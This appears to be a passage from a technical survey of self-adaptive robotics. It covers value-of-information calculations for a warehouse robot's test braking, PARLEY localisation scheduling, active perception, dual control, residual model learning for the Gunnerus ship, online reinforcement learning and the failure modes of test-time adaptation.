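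Exchangeability is the harder condition for a robot to meet. A robot that made its 99 stops on one afternoon in one aisle has not sampled the whole building, and if it then meets spilled oil, the bound of 0.32 does not protect it against a μ of 0.10. A self-adaptive robot also breaks the condition by its own actions. When it caps its speed at 1.4 m/s, the wheels slip less than they did in the calibration stops, so the network receives different data. When it chooses the route with the highest estimated friction, it favours aisles where the network overestimates friction, and the bound fails more often there than in the calibration set. When it retrains the network, it has to calibrate again, because the 99 overestimates came from the old network.

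Statisticians have weakened the condition in several ways. If the engineers can estimate how much more common each kind of input has become, they can weight the calibration stops accordingly. *Split Conformal Prediction and Non-Exchangeable Data* (2022) shows that for some non-exchangeable data the coverage drops to 1 − α − η, where η is an allowance for the departure from exchangeability. Adaptive conformal inference instead widens or narrows the bound according to how often it has failed in operation. This method requires the true values, and in robot path planning, according to *ELLIPSE*, usually only a human annotator can supply them. The warehouse robot can measure friction itself, but only by braking hard, so it may have to make some stops just to measure it.

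## Acting to gather missing information

Stopping only to measure friction takes time, so the robot's software needs a rule for when to do it. Researchers who study self-adaptive systems call such an action an uncertainty-reduction tactic. Moreno, Camara and colleagues (2018), in *Uncertainty Reduction in Self-Adaptive Systems*, introduced the idea with the example of a web server whose alarm reports a possible break-in. The controller can restore the server, restore both the server and its database, do nothing, or scan the server to find out whether an attacker is inside. The scan repairs nothing, so it is worth running only if its result could change which of the other three actions the controller takes.

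A mobile robot can drive to another position for a better view, as in the example Kreutz, Weiss and Trapp (2023) give in *Towards Uncertainty Reduction Tactics for Behavior Adaptation*. They find such tactics hard to build into a robot's plans because the benefit depends heavily on the situation. In *Reasoning about sensing uncertainty and its reduction in decision-making for self-adaptation*, Cámara, Peng and colleagues (2018) simulated an attack on a web service and found that accounting for sensor uncertainty improved decisions whether or not the system could also reduce it.

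### What an observation is worth

The expected value of information is the amount by which an observation lowers the expected cost of acting. Let θ be the unknown quantity, C(a, θ) the cost of action a, and z the result of the observation. Then

VOI = min_a E[C(a, θ)] − E_z[ min_a E[C(a, θ) | z] ].

The term before the minus sign is the expected cost of the best action without the observation. The term after it is the expected cost when the robot sees z and then picks the best action, averaged over the possible values of z. The observation is worth making if VOI exceeds the cost of making it. If no possible result would change the action, VOI is zero, even if the robot would learn a lot.

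In the warehouse, θ is the friction coefficient μ, which is either 0.2 or 0.4, and C is the time for a 60 m route. A safety rule restricts the choice of a. As long as 0.2 is possible, the robot must drive at 1.41 m/s, so that it can stop within 0.51 m, and the route takes 42.4 s. If a test brake shows that μ is 0.4, the robot can drive at 2 m/s and needs 30 s. With a probability p that μ is 0.4, and a test that is always right,

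VOI = 42.4 − [30p + 42.4(1 − p)] = 12.4p seconds.

A test that takes 4 s saves time on average if 12.4p is more than 4, which means p must be above about 0.32. At p = 0.5 the test saves the robot 2.2 s on average, and at p = 0.2 it adds 1.5 s.

The threshold depends on how much the robot can use the test result. On a 15 m route, the higher speed saves only 3.1 s, so the test is never worth running. If the robot will drive the 60 m route ten times before the floor changes, the possible saving is 124 s, and the test is worth running at any p above 0.03.

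Real tests are sometimes wrong. If the test fails to recognise a dry floor one time in five, its value drops to 9.9p and the threshold rises to 0.40. Reporting 0.4 on a wet floor is a worse error, but it raises the test's calculated value if the formula counts only seconds, because the robot drives faster and saves time. Engineers therefore have to limit the rate of that error separately rather than trade it against delivery time.

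### PARLEY and the price of localisation

PARLEY works out such decisions in advance for a whole mission. Carwehl, Imrie and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Synthesis of Uncertainty Reduction Controllers*, motivate it with the example of an underwater robot that drifts with the current and has to surface for a GPS fix. Surfacing takes time and energy, so the robot should do it more often near rocks than in open water. PARLEY leaves the existing adaptation loop in place and adds a second controller that only sets how often the loop collects new information.

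The main test uses a simulated robot on a 10 by 10 grid. It starts in one corner, must reach the opposite one, and fails if it hits an obstacle. In the published model, each move has a 1% chance of going in each of the three wrong directions, perhaps because a wheel slips. The robot registers every move as successful, so its estimated position drifts away from the true one. The chance of ten correct moves in a row is 0.97¹⁰, or 74%. A localisation service corrects the estimate completely, but using it counts as five moves.

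PARLEY builds the second controller in four steps:

1. Engineers describe the robot, its movement controller and the grid as a discrete-time Markov chain, which is a list of states with a fixed probability of passing from each state to each other one. A state includes both the true position and the estimated one.
2. A tool adds an adjustable number for each estimated position, namely how many moves the robot makes between localisations there. With 100 cells and intervals from 1 to 10, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible policies.
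3. A genetic search program, EvoChecker, keeps a population of 100 policies and varies them over 40 generations. For each policy a probabilistic model checker, PRISM, calculates the probability of reaching the goal and the expected cost from the Markov chain.
4. The search returns the policies that no other policy it found beats on both success and cost, and a person picks one.

For their example map, Carwehl and colleagues require a success probability above 80% and a cost below 100 moves. Under the policy they pick, the robot localises often where the planned path runs close to an obstacle. The policy uses the longest interval between localisations in cells that the robot enters only by mistake. They suspect this is because the robot can estimate that it is in such a cell only just after localising.

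They then generated 90 random maps and compared PARLEY with ten fixed schedules, from localising after every move to localising after every tenth. For each map they set nine combinations of minimum success and maximum cost, and measured how much of the range of acceptable trade-offs each method's policies covered. The table gives the number of maps on which PARLEY was significantly better, significantly worse, or not significantly different.

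| Minimum success | Cost up to 60 | Cost up to 80 | Cost up to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 29 / 34 / 27 | 36 / 27 / 27 | 37 / 22 / 31 |
| 70% | 46 / 11 / 33 | 48 / 11 / 31 | 45 / 11 / 34 |
| 80% | 60 / 12 / 18 | 54 / 12 / 24 | 50 / 11 / 29 |

PARLEY was better in 405 of the 810 cases, worse in 151 and about equal in 254. Its advantage was largest when the mission had to succeed at least 80% of the time on a budget of 60. The route takes 18 moves without detours, which leaves 42 of the budget for localisation, enough for eight fixes. A fixed schedule has to spread these evenly, whereas PARLEY can concentrate them near the obstacles.

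Every fixed schedule is also a possible PARLEY policy, with the same interval in all 100 cells, so a perfect search could never do worse than a fixed schedule. The 151 losses must come from the genetic search, which tries about 4,000 of the 10¹⁰⁰ possible policies. Starting the search from the ten fixed schedules would probably remove most of the losses.

The calculated success probabilities are exact for the model, but their accuracy for a real robot depends on the model's assumptions of 1% error rates and a perfect localisation service. Carwehl and colleagues acknowledge that a real service would rarely be perfect. In a physics simulator, they also applied PARLEY to a TurtleBot with a slightly weak left wheel and obtained 30 policies to choose from instead of five. This shows that the method can handle a robot with a heading and continuous motion, but having more policies is not evidence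 of fewer crashes. Carwehl and colleagues estimate that the search would take 83 minutes for 2,500 policies on a 20 by 20 grid, which is too long for a robot to repeat it each time its surroundings change.

### Choosing where to look

PARLEY's robot decides only when to observe, but a robot with a movable camera also has to decide what to observe. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Active Visual Perception*, define active perception by the reason for the action. A robot that takes a wider turn to see round a shelf is using active perception, while a robot that just receives new images as it drives is not.

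The usual rule is to choose the view v with the largest expected fall in entropy H, the measure of uncertainty from the previous section. If b is the robot's current probability distribution over what it does not know, the rule is

v* = arg max_v { H(b) − E_z[H(b | z, v)] }.

If there is a 50% chance that a pallet stands behind a corner, the entropy is 0.69. A view that settles the question removes all of it, while a blurred view that gives the right answer 80% of the time lowers it by only 0.19 on average, to 0.50. In robotics, choosing between such views is called next-best-view planning, which *Look as You Leap* (Meng, Flores and colleagues, 2025) describes as planning sensor positions to maximise information gain, subject to constraints such as obstacles and movement cost.

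To compare views, a robot has to predict how good each one will be before it gets there. Meng and colleagues train a neural network to predict how well a detector would work, given the camera's position relative to a target. The planner minimises the path length plus a weight α times the predicted loss of perception quality. In simulation and on real robots, it outperformed planners based on reinforcement learning and on trajectory optimisation. The method assumes the robot already has the positions of all obstacles and targets, so it helps the robot keep a known object in view but would not find an unknown one.

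A robot that chooses where to look by entropy alone can also point its camera at the wrong place. Suppose the robot has a 5% chance of crossing the part of the hall where the pallet's corner is. It has a 60% chance of following its planned route, and someone may have moved a rack into that route, with a probability of 10%. The entropy of the rack's position is only 0.33, which is lower than the corner's, so the robot looks at the corner. If it instead multiplies each entropy by the chance that it will go that way, the corner scores 0.03 and the rack 0.20, so it looks at the rack.

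Qian, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Object- and Task-Aware Active Perception for Safe Navigation of Mobile Manipulators*, built a robot that uses such weights. It has an arm on a wheeled base, a fixed camera on the base and a second camera on the hand, and it works in rooms where people move furniture between visits. For each object in its map, the software keeps two counts, α and β, of evidence that the object is still in place and evidence that it has moved. The variance

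αβ / [(α + β)²(α + β + 1)]

serves as the uncertainty. It is 0.083 when both counts are 1, and 0.008 when α is 9 and β is 1. If the robot hasn't seen an object for a long time, the software adds artificial evidence of change, so the variance grows again.

The robot divides the floor into cells and calculates an entropy for each,

h = ½ ln(2πe σ²/g²),

where σ² is a scaled version of that variance and g is how steeply the distance to the nearest obstacle changes with position. It then averages h over the cells, weighted by how likely the base is to pass through each one on its planned path. Out of ten or so possible positions for the hand camera, the software picks the one with the largest predicted fall in this weighted average. The prediction is optimistic, since it imagines one result in which the object has stayed and one in which it has moved, and keeps whichever leaves less uncertainty.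 The controller gives priority to driving, and moves the camera only as far as it can without making the base follow its path less accurately.

Qian and colleagues compared five ways of pointing the hand camera in three real scenes, with three laps in each. One scene was fairly open, and every method completed it. The other two, L-shaped walls and a cluttered office, had obstacles hidden behind turns. Recall is the share of real obstacles that ended up in the robot's map.

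| Hand camera | Laps completed | Recall, L-shaped walls | Recall, office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed forwards | 3 of 9 | 30.6% | 25.1% |
| Random | 3 of 9 | 30.4% | 58.3% |
| Map uncertainty only | 3 of 9 | 28.4% | 37.9% |
| Towards the path ahead | 6 of 9 | 31.2% | 47.5% |
| Map uncertainty weighted by task | 9 of 9 | 73.0% | 70.0% |

In the office, random pointing found more of the obstacles than looking along the path, but the robot collided on all three laps. When it looked along the path, it completed all three. The outcome depended on whether the robot had seen the obstacle next to its turn, which supports weighting by task. However, the task-weighted method was more prone to mapping false obstacles. Among the L-shaped walls, only 71.4% of what it mapped was really there, compared with 90% or more for the other methods.

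Nine laps are a small sample, and they provide less evidence than nine independent trials would, because each method completed either all three laps in a scene or none. All five methods used a planner that could route the robot through space it had not yet seen. Qian and colleagues did not include a robot that simply slows down at blind corners, so the experiment shows that looking in the right place works better than looking elsewhere, but not that it works better than slowing down.

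Their robot always picks some view and never decides that it has seen enough. *When to Make a Decision* (da Silva Barros, Kerzel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a criterion for when to stop looking. A robot told to collect all the mugs in a room would choose at each step between looking from elsewhere, inspecting an object (by opening a cupboard, for instance), asking the user, and carrying out the task. It would act once its confidence passed a threshold. This is a proposed design, with no results yet. A single threshold would also be a poor substitute for the value of information, because 80% confidence may be enough to fetch a mug but far too little to scrape a laptop lid.

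### Actions that pursue the goal and probe at once

A robot can often learn from something it has to do anyway, without taking a separate action to observe. If the warehouse robot must stop at a loading bay, it can brake hard instead of gently to measure friction in almost no extra time. Control theorists call this dual control, a theory dating to A. A. Feldbaum's work in 1960. A control input has a dual effect if it can change the robot's future uncertainty as well as its future position.

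Hu and Fisac (2022), in *Active Uncertainty Reduction for Human-Robot Interaction*, apply dual control to driving among people, whose intentions no sensor can measure. Let x be the positions and speeds of all vehicles, b the robot's probability distribution over the person's intentions, u the robot's action and ℓ its immediate cost. The lowest expected cost from step k onwards is

V_k(x, b) = min_u { ℓ(x, u) + E[V_{k+1}(x′, b′)] }.

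The next distribution b′ depends on how the person reacts, and therefore on the robot's action u. An action that provokes an informative reaction makes b′ sharper, which lets the robot choose better later and lowers V_{k+1}. Solving the equation therefore makes the robot probe exactly as much as the expected reduction in V_{k+1} justifies, which applies the value of information to a sequence of actions.

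Nobody can solve this equation exactly except in the simplest cases. Explicit methods avoid solving it by giving the robot a bonus of λ for each unit of entropy it removes, but engineers have to tune λ, and the robot may collect information it has no use for. Hu and Fisac's implicit method approximates the equation. It builds a tree of possible futures, with a few sampled intentions and reactions at each branch. To keep the tree small, it includes what the robot would learn only for the first few steps.

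In a simulated highway test, a robot car tries to overtake a human driver who may be attentive or distracted and may prefer the left or the right lane. In one run, the implicit planner approached along the middle of the road, and the driver's reaction showed which lane he preferred. When his preference changed after six seconds, the robot turned sharply to the right and avoided a crash. All the planners without a dual effect crashed in that run. In another run, the implicit planner overtook within six seconds, while a planner that only updated its estimates passively stayed behind the human for the full ten seconds, even though the driver would have made room.

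Hu and Fisac ran 100 trials for each setting of each planner. The implicit planner's collision rate stayed below 15% even at its most aggressive setting. The explicit planner also achieved low collision rates, but its driving cost was consistently higher.

A collision rate near 15% would be unacceptable on a road. The rate was this high partly because the experiments penalized collisions heavily instead of forbidding them. Hu and Fisac point out that a shield, which overrides dangerous actions at run time, could give a firmer safety guarantee. The simulated humans also came from the same kind of game-theoretic model that the planner used to predict them, and real drivers will fit that model less well. The planner was also too slow, needing an average of 0.48 s to plan each 0.2 s step with one human and 4 s with three.

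### Keeping the probing action safe

A robot probes because it lacks knowledge, so it cannot use that knowledge to show that the probe is safe. The test brake is a simple case. The robot hopes to find that μ is 0.4, in which case it stops from 2 m/s within 0.51 m. But 0.2 is still possible, so it needs 1.02 m of clear floor. In general, if M is the set of values not yet ruled out, the clear distance must be at least

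max_{μ in M} v²/(2μg).

If spilled oil with a μ of 0.1 is possible, the robot needs 2.04 m. The set M should come from what engineers know about floors and spills rather than from a network's own margin of error, which may be too narrow on the floor the robot needs to test.

A slower test needs less room. From 1 m/s, the robot stops within 0.25 m at a μ of 0.2 and within 0.51 m on oil. The robot also learns less from a slower test, because the stopping distances for 0.2 and 0.4 differ by only 13 cm instead of 51 cm, so a small error in measuring distance matters more. The robot can start slowly and, if the result rules out oil, repeat the test at 2 m/s with 1.02 m of clear floor instead of 2.04 m.

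The same problem arises on a larger scale with ships. To find out how a ship responds to its rudder, crews make a zig-zag run. In a common version, they put the rudder 10° to one side, wait until the heading has changed by 10°, put the rudder 10° to the other side, and repeat. After each reversal the ship keeps turning the old way for a while, and engineers use the recorded overshoot to update its motion model. A larger overshoot also means that the run needs more room. At 4 m/s, a ship that spends a minute at an average of 10° off its course moves 42 m sideways, and at 20° it moves 82 m. After a change to the hull, the old model's prediction of the overshoot may be wrong, so the crew needs enough clear water for the largest plausible overshoot. The area also needs to be clear of traffic, since other vessels cannot easily predict where a zig-zagging ship will go.

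The places where a robot can test safely often differ from the places where it needs the answer. A test on an empty, dry stretch of aisle 7 gives the robot little information about the wet patch at the blind corner, and a ship handles differently in deep water than in a shallow harbour. The robot must either assume that the two places are alike or run a slower, less informative test where the answer matters.

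Touching things may change a robot's surroundings more than stopping or steering does. Li and colleagues warn that a robot that pushes or grasps an object to learn about it may damage it or create a state that the robot can't reverse. They recommend physical interaction only where moving the camera cannot safely provide the evidence. For example, a laptop robot could scrape one corner of a mark to find out whether it is a sticker or a printed logo, but this would damage a logo, which the test was meant to prevent. Taking another photograph from a low angle is a better first step because it might show a sticker's raised edge.

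These conditions apply to each probing action when the robot is about to start it. A checker can test them beforehand, and a run-time override can stop the action if someone walks into the clear space.

### When the uncertainty estimate is wrong

Every method in this section uses an uncertainty estimate to decide what to observe, so errors in that estimate misdirect the search. Suppose the robot has time for one test brake. In aisle 3, the five friction networks give different predictions, with a spread of 0.05. In aisle 7, where someone has spilled oil, they all give the same wrong value, about 0.40. The robot tests aisle 3, which lowers its average uncertainty, and then drives into aisle 7 at 2 m/s. More generally, Li and colleagues say that inaccurate uncertainty can make a system look for the wrong evidence and reinforce a false belief.

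The value-of-information formula fails in the same way. If the network assigns too low a probability to μ being 0.4, the robot skips a useful test and drives slowly, which only loses time. If the software is overconfident and treats 0.4 as certain, the calculated value of testing is zero, because no result could change the plan. The robot then drives fast without testing μ or keeping a safety margin.

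A robot can also choose the wrong tests if it mixes up the two kinds of uncertainty. Suppose friction on a gritty floor varies from stop to stop with a standard deviation of 0.10, and the networks disagree by only 0.01. A robot that tests wherever total uncertainty is highest will test the grit, where it can remove at most 1% of the variance. It will skip the unfamiliar coating from the previous section, where total uncertainty is slightly lower but comes mostly from disagreement that tests could remove.

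PARLEY has a similar problem. If the real chance of a move in each wrong direction is 3% instead of 1%, the chance of ten correct moves in a row falls from 74% to 39%, but the robot would still use the intervals calculated for 1%.

Part of the remedy is to make some observations regardless of the estimate. Test braking in every aisle once a shift would find the oil, although it is inefficient by the formula. The artificial ageing in Qian and colleagues' map has a similar effect, since it brings the camera back to objects the software had counted as settled. Li and colleagues also recommend comparing the predicted value of each observation with the improvement it actually brought. For the warehouse robot, that means logging how far each test moved the friction estimate. If tests in places with a stated margin of 0.03 keep moving it by 0.2, the margins are wrong, and the robot has been choosing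 its tests in the wrong order.

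## Updating the learned model during operation

A measurement reduces uncertainty only if the robot's software changes to fit it. Suppose the warehouse robot's test brakes keep showing less friction than its network predicted. The software can store a corrected μ for one aisle in the environment model, or it can update the network, which changes every estimate the network makes from then on. Updating the network can correct errors on floors the robot hasn't tested yet, but it can also create errors on floors where the old network was right.

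### A physical model plus a learned correction

A robot rarely has to learn from nothing how it moves, because engineers usually have a physical model that is roughly right. Residual learning keeps that model and trains a network only on its errors. If x is the robot's state (its position and speed, for example) and u is the command it receives, the prediction for the next step is

x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t) + g(x_t, u_t),

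where f is the physical model and g is the learned correction. The training target for g is the residual, r_t = x_{t+1} − f(x_t, u_t), using the state that the robot actually reached. The robot can calculate it from its own log.

Suppose the warehouse robot brakes fully from 2 m/s. With μ = 0.4, f predicts a speed of 1.61 m/s after 0.1 s, but the robot measures 1.70 m/s, so the residual is 0.09 m/s. If this happens whenever the robot carries a heavy load, g learns to add about 0.09 m/s for heavy loads and nothing for light ones.

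The correction g needs less data than a network that learns the whole motion, because the physical model f already predicts most of it. *Data-driven enhancement to ship dynamic model for motion prediction*, a 2023 doctoral thesis, gives another reason to keep f: experts can interpret and trust a physical model, even though it tends to fit full-scale data poorly. Engineers can also limit g to, say, 0.1 m/s per step, so that an unfamiliar input cannot move a single prediction far from what f predicts.

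How well a learned correction works depends on the model it corrects. *A Hybrid Data-driven Model of Ship Roll* (2023) describes a correction trained on simulated recordings of a hull rolling freely until it came to rest. The correction greatly improved predictions of roll in waves, even though the training data included no waves, but the result was sensitive to errors in the simple model of the wave forces. If engineers fix a fault in the model f, they also have to retrain the correction g, because it would otherwise still compensate for that fault.

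### Updating everything or a few coefficients

A robot can update all the weights of g, or it can split g into learned features φ_i, which stay fixed, and a few coefficients a_i:

g(x, u) = a₁φ₁(x, u) + … + a_kφ_k(x, u).

Engineers train the features beforehand, on data from many conditions. In operation the robot looks only for the coefficients that minimise

Σ_t (r_t − Σ_i a_i φ_i)² + λ Σ_i (a_i − a_i⁰)²,

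where a_i⁰ are the coefficients before the update and λ sets how strongly the formula resists change. This problem has a single best solution for any λ above zero, and a small computer can find it between two control steps. With one constant feature (φ = 1), a starting value of zero and n residuals that average r̄, the solution is a = n r̄/(n + λ). If λ is 5 and the residuals average 0.09 m/s, five stops give a correction of 0.045 and 45 stops give 0.081. A larger λ protects against a few odd measurements but makes the robot slower to respond to a real change.

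Updating the whole network allows g to take almost any form, but it requires more data, and a change made for one situation can alter the output in all the others. Updating only the coefficients avoids most of these problems if some combination of the features fits the new situation. Features learned from dry and wet floors, for example, may have no combination that describes a broken wheel.

The best-known example of the coefficient method is Neural-Fly, a drone controller from the California Institute of Technology. O'Connell, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds*, trained the features on 12 minutes of flight data from several wind speeds. Their training method removed wind-specific information from the features and left the coefficients to capture it. In flight, the drone continuously updated the coefficients using its prediction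 error and its distance from the planned path. In a wind tunnel, at wind speeds up to 12.1 m/s, its average tracking error was about two-thirds lower than with a conventional nonlinear controller and at least a third lower than with two controllers that compensate for disturbances without learned features. The researchers proved that the error shrinks to within a bound, but the bound grows with the part of the wind force that the features cannot represent.

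Later work has extended both approaches. *MAGIC-VFM* (Lupu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) applies the coefficient method to ground vehicles. Its features also use camera images, so the correction can change with the terrain in view. Other researchers update the whole model while the robot works, as in the online reinforcement learning described below.

### A ship that grew by five metres

One of the four use cases of the RoboSAPIENS project is the *Gunnerus*, a research vessel that belongs to the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU). The ship received refitted thrusters in 2015 and a 5 m hull extension in 2018. Engineers have a precise dynamic model of the shorter ship, but it does not fit the longer one, for which they have little data. According to *EU RIA*, NTNU's description of its part in the project, sea trials take a long time, so the researchers plan to combine the model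 of a reference ship with the limited data from the target ship.

The researchers plan to derive a rough model of the longer ship from the old model, then train a network on the new recordings to correct the rough model's predictions. This works only if the two ships behave alike. *Knowledge transfer strategy for enhancement of ship maneuvering model* (2023), which tested a similar transfer on two full-scale vessels, therefore compares the ships' configurations and manoeuvrability first. A ship that is 5 m longer will probably pass such a check, but turning is the behaviour most likely to have changed with the extension, so the new data should include turns, such as those in a zig-zag run.

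A monitor triggers an update when the predictor underperforms. The software records data from that moment until a preset later time, and the Analyse step looks for the main cause of the error. The Plan step then updates the network. The software adopts the new version if the Legitimate step confirms that it predicts better and it also passes a trustworthiness check. Otherwise, the loop returns to Plan. One question the project set out to answer is how much data an update needs.

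The published prediction errors for *Gunnerus* were measured before the ship was extended. In *A Hybrid Approach to Motion Prediction for Ship Docking*, Skulstad, Li and colleagues used recordings of 88 dockings in 2016 and 2017, 68 for training and 20 for testing. A physical model predicted the ship's position up to 30 seconds ahead, and an ensemble of networks designed for time series predicted the physical model's error. On the test dockings, this correction reduced the average error at 30 seconds from 8.9 m to 4.7 m, still about half the width of the ship. In three of the 20 dockings, the corrected prediction's error was not much lower than the physical model's average error. Two of these were at a dock missing from the training data, and the third was at a port that appeared there only once. The correction therefore helped least where there was least training data, even with a year of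 data from an unchanged hull. *Incorporating Approximate Dynamics Into Data-Driven Calibrator* (2021) also reports much better predictions for *Gunnerus*, using a network that receives the physical model's estimated states as inputs.

One of the test dockings shows why the loop has to find the cause of an error before correcting it. Near the dock in Trondheim, the current of the river Nidelva gave the physical model a steady error of about 5 m, because the ship has no sensor for currents. A monitor that checks only the size of the error could wrongly register this as a change in the ship. An update that then added a constant 5 m shift to the predictor would correct the error at that dock but cause a 5 m error in still water.

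*Adaptive Data-driven Predictor of Ship Maneuvering Motion Under Varying Ocean Environments*, by Wang, Skulstad and colleagues, describes a ship-motion predictor that assesses external conditions to decide whether and when to adapt. The predictor is a Gaussian process, a statistical model that bases each prediction on similar past cases. In simulation, updating helped most in weather that was new to the predictor.

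### Reinforcement learning on the job

The *Gunnerus* plan updates only a prediction. In *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback*, Domberg and Schildbach (2026) also update the policy, the network that chooses the robot's actions. They build on DreamerV3, a reinforcement learning program that trains the policy together with a latent world model, which compresses observations into a short vector and predicts how actions change that vector. The policy learns mostly by practising inside the world model, so it needs fewer trials on the real robot.

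Change detection relies on the world model's errors. At each step the model predicts the next 15 observations and rewards (the score the robot gets for doing its task well). Once the real values are in, the software calculates the average error of each measured quantity x,

e_x = (1/15) Σ_i |x̂_{t+i} − x_{t+i}|,

and averages these errors over all quantities to get the observation residual. It calculates a reward residual in the same way. If either residual lies more than three standard deviations from its rolling mean, the software starts retraining both networks.

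This threshold is simple but has weaknesses. If the two residuals were independent and normally distributed, each would cross it by chance about once every 370 steps. Since either can start retraining, a robot running at 20 steps per second would have a false alarm about every 9 seconds. A slow change may also go unnoticed, because the rolling mean moves along with it.

To decide when adaptation has finished, the software checks whether several measures have settled. Besides the reward and the two residuals, Domberg and Schildbach monitor three signals from the training:

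- the dynamics loss, which is the world model's error in predicting how the state changes
- the advantage magnitude, which shows how much better the chosen actions are than the program expected, and so how much the policy is still improving
- the value loss, which is the error in predicting long-term reward.

No single measure is enough to show that learning has converged. The policy may seem to have converged because the world model does not yet represent the difficult situations. The world model may also seem to have converged until the policy tries something new.

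They tested the method on three robots. In a simulated walking figure, they halved the gear ratio of a random joint. The figure recovered within 10,000 steps, or about two minutes of simulated time, though it still tripped occasionally. In a simulation of the four-legged robot ANYmal, they cut the speed of the three motors in one hind leg to a third. The gait stabilised after an average of about 5,000 steps, or four minutes, over nine runs. In a further run, the measures never settled and the software correctly abandoned the update.

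The third test used a physical 1:10-scale model car. After training in simulation, the car drove jerkily on the real track, came too close to the walls and crashed. Its driving stabilised after about eight minutes of further learning, and it took roughly another 25 minutes to reach the rewards it had achieved in simulation. For much of that time, it learned to drive faster and take corners more tightly. An operator who cared mainly about safety would have stopped the learning once the car drove steadily. Domberg and Schildbach similarly argue that a damaged inspection robot may only need to adapt well enough to reach a safe place and wait for a mechanic.

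The researchers then put socks on the car's rear wheels to reduce friction. The car sometimes spun in corners and its reward fell by about 20%, but the observation residual, which averages the prediction errors for several quantities, hardly rose. Only the error in predicting the car's turning rate showed a clear peak, and the averaging hid it. A warehouse robot would do better with a separate threshold for each quantity that matters for safety, because an averaged error might not reveal a change in friction until the robot slides.

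Domberg and Schildbach acknowledge that the method has a safety gap. A robot using reinforcement learning has to make a mistake several times before it learns to avoid it, and they consider this unconstrained exploration unacceptable in most real uses. They suggest combining the method with safe reinforcement learning or with a supervising controller that blocks dangerous actions. They tested neither, so the results show that a robot can recover its performance but don't establish that it can do so without accidents.

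### Adapting without knowing the right answer

The model car gets feedback on its predictions within a second, but a camera network that labels patches of floor as free or blocked usually gets none. Test-time adaptation updates a network on unlabelled incoming data, and its most common form minimises entropy. *Tent* (2021), by Wang, Shelhamer and others, established this method. For each batch of images, the software calculates the average entropy of the network's predictions and adjusts a small share of the weights to lower that average.

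This can improve accuracy. If the new camera images are slightly darker than the training images, and the network still labels most of them correctly, making it more confident tends to strengthen the correct labels. But the formula contains no information about which labels are correct. With two classes, and probability p for one of them, the slope of the entropy is

dH/dp = ln((1 − p)/p),

which is negative whenever p is above 0.5. Lowering the entropy therefore always favours the label that is already ahead.

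Suppose the network wrongly labels a dark pallet on the floor as free space with a probability of 0.60. After the update, the probability is 0.95.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "free" | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Probability of "obstacle" (correct) | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Entropy | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| Loss on the true label, −ln p(obstacle) | 0.92 | 3.00 |

The network has improved by the measure that the software minimises. Its accuracy has not changed, because the label was wrong before the update and is still wrong. But if the planner slows the robot wherever the probability of an obstacle is above 0.10, the robot would have slowed down here before the update and would not do so now.

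The average loss can also fail to show that an update has made the network more confident in a wrong label. For example, the network might label ten patches with a confidence of 0.60 each, getting nine right and the pallet wrong. If the update raises all ten confidences to 0.95, the average loss falls from 0.55 to 0.35. It would rise only if more than about 18% of the labels were wrong.

Over longer periods, entropy minimisation can ruin a network, since a network that labels everything "free" with complete confidence has an entropy of zero. In *RDumb* (2023), Press, Schneider and colleagues ran adaptation methods on long streams of gradually changing image corruptions. All but one of the leading methods eventually did worse than a network that never adapted. *The Entropy Enigma* (2024), by Press, Shwartz-Ziv and others, offers an explanation. At first, the updates bring the network's internal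 representation of new images closer to that of its training images, which improves accuracy. After many updates, the two representations move far apart and accuracy falls.

Han, Na and Hwang (2025), in *Ranked Entropy Minimization for Continual Test-Time Adaptation*, again observed networks collapsing to a single label. Their remedy hides progressively larger parts of each image and requires the network to be less certain when more is hidden. *COME* (2025), by Zhang, Bian and others, borrows from evidential networks. It reserves part of the probability for "don't know", which reduces the update's tendency to make the network confident about unreliable images. Both remedies make collapse less likely, but neither gives the network the correct label for the dark patch, "pallet".

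These studies tested image classifiers on standard collections of photographs. Unlike those classifiers, a robot can get the true label later. When it moves closer to the patch, its laser scanner may detect the pallet, and the software can then train on the earlier image with the correct label. Where such labels are available, they are a much better basis for updating the model than entropy.

### Forgetting and overfitting to recent data

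Even when the labels are correct, training a network on new data can degrade what it learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. It happens because the network uses the same weights in many situations, and training on one situation does nothing to preserve the output in the others. Suppose the warehouse robot retrains its friction network during two dry weeks. The network may gradually stop distinguishing dry concrete from wet and output 0.4 for both. The robot would then need twice its planned stopping distance on the next wet floor.

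Overfitting to recent data is a related problem. If the robot retrains on ten stops in one aisle, the network may learn that aisle's scratches and lighting instead of friction. It then predicts those ten stops very well but predicts other stops worse than before.

The usual remedy for forgetting is replay, which mixes stored examples from earlier conditions into each update. Another method penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. A third keeps a separate model for each condition and switches between them, which takes little memory if the models differ only in a few coefficients. However, the robot must then recognise the condition correctly, and a half-wet aisle may fit neither the wet model nor the dry one.

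Domberg and Schildbach instead train only on data recorded after the change. They argue that a car with socks on its wheels might take corners too fast for longer if it kept training on data from when it had better grip. Their choice makes sense for a permanent change, but a warehouse floor will be wet again, and the data from earlier wet periods will then be useful. For *Gunnerus*, data on how the old hull responded to its rudder is out of date, but data on the current at a particular dock may still be useful. NTNU's *RoboSAPIENS*, an overview of the project, lists forgetting and distribution shift among the problems that the project's deep learning work should address.

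### Testing an update and limiting its effect

The first safeguard is a test on data that the update did not use. Neighbouring measurements are nearly identical, so engineers should hold out whole episodes rather than single measurements. Skulstad and colleagues' 20 test dockings contain 20,000 time steps but amount to little more than 20 independent cases. The test data should also include earlier conditions, to reveal forgetting, and rare dangerous cases such as dark pallets. The update should have to pass the test on each group separately, because dry floors and empty aisles would dominate an overall average.

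Small test sets can reveal only frequent failures. If an updated network passes all of 30 independent tests, its true failure rate could still be almost 10%, at 95% confidence. If it passes all of 300, the upper limit is about 1%.

Repeated attempts weaken the test further. In the *Gunnerus* loop, Plan produces another update whenever one is rejected. If each useless update has a 5% chance of passing by luck, and the attempts are independent, there is about a 40% chance that at least one of ten will pass. The software therefore needs fresh test data after several rejections, or a limit on the number of attempts.

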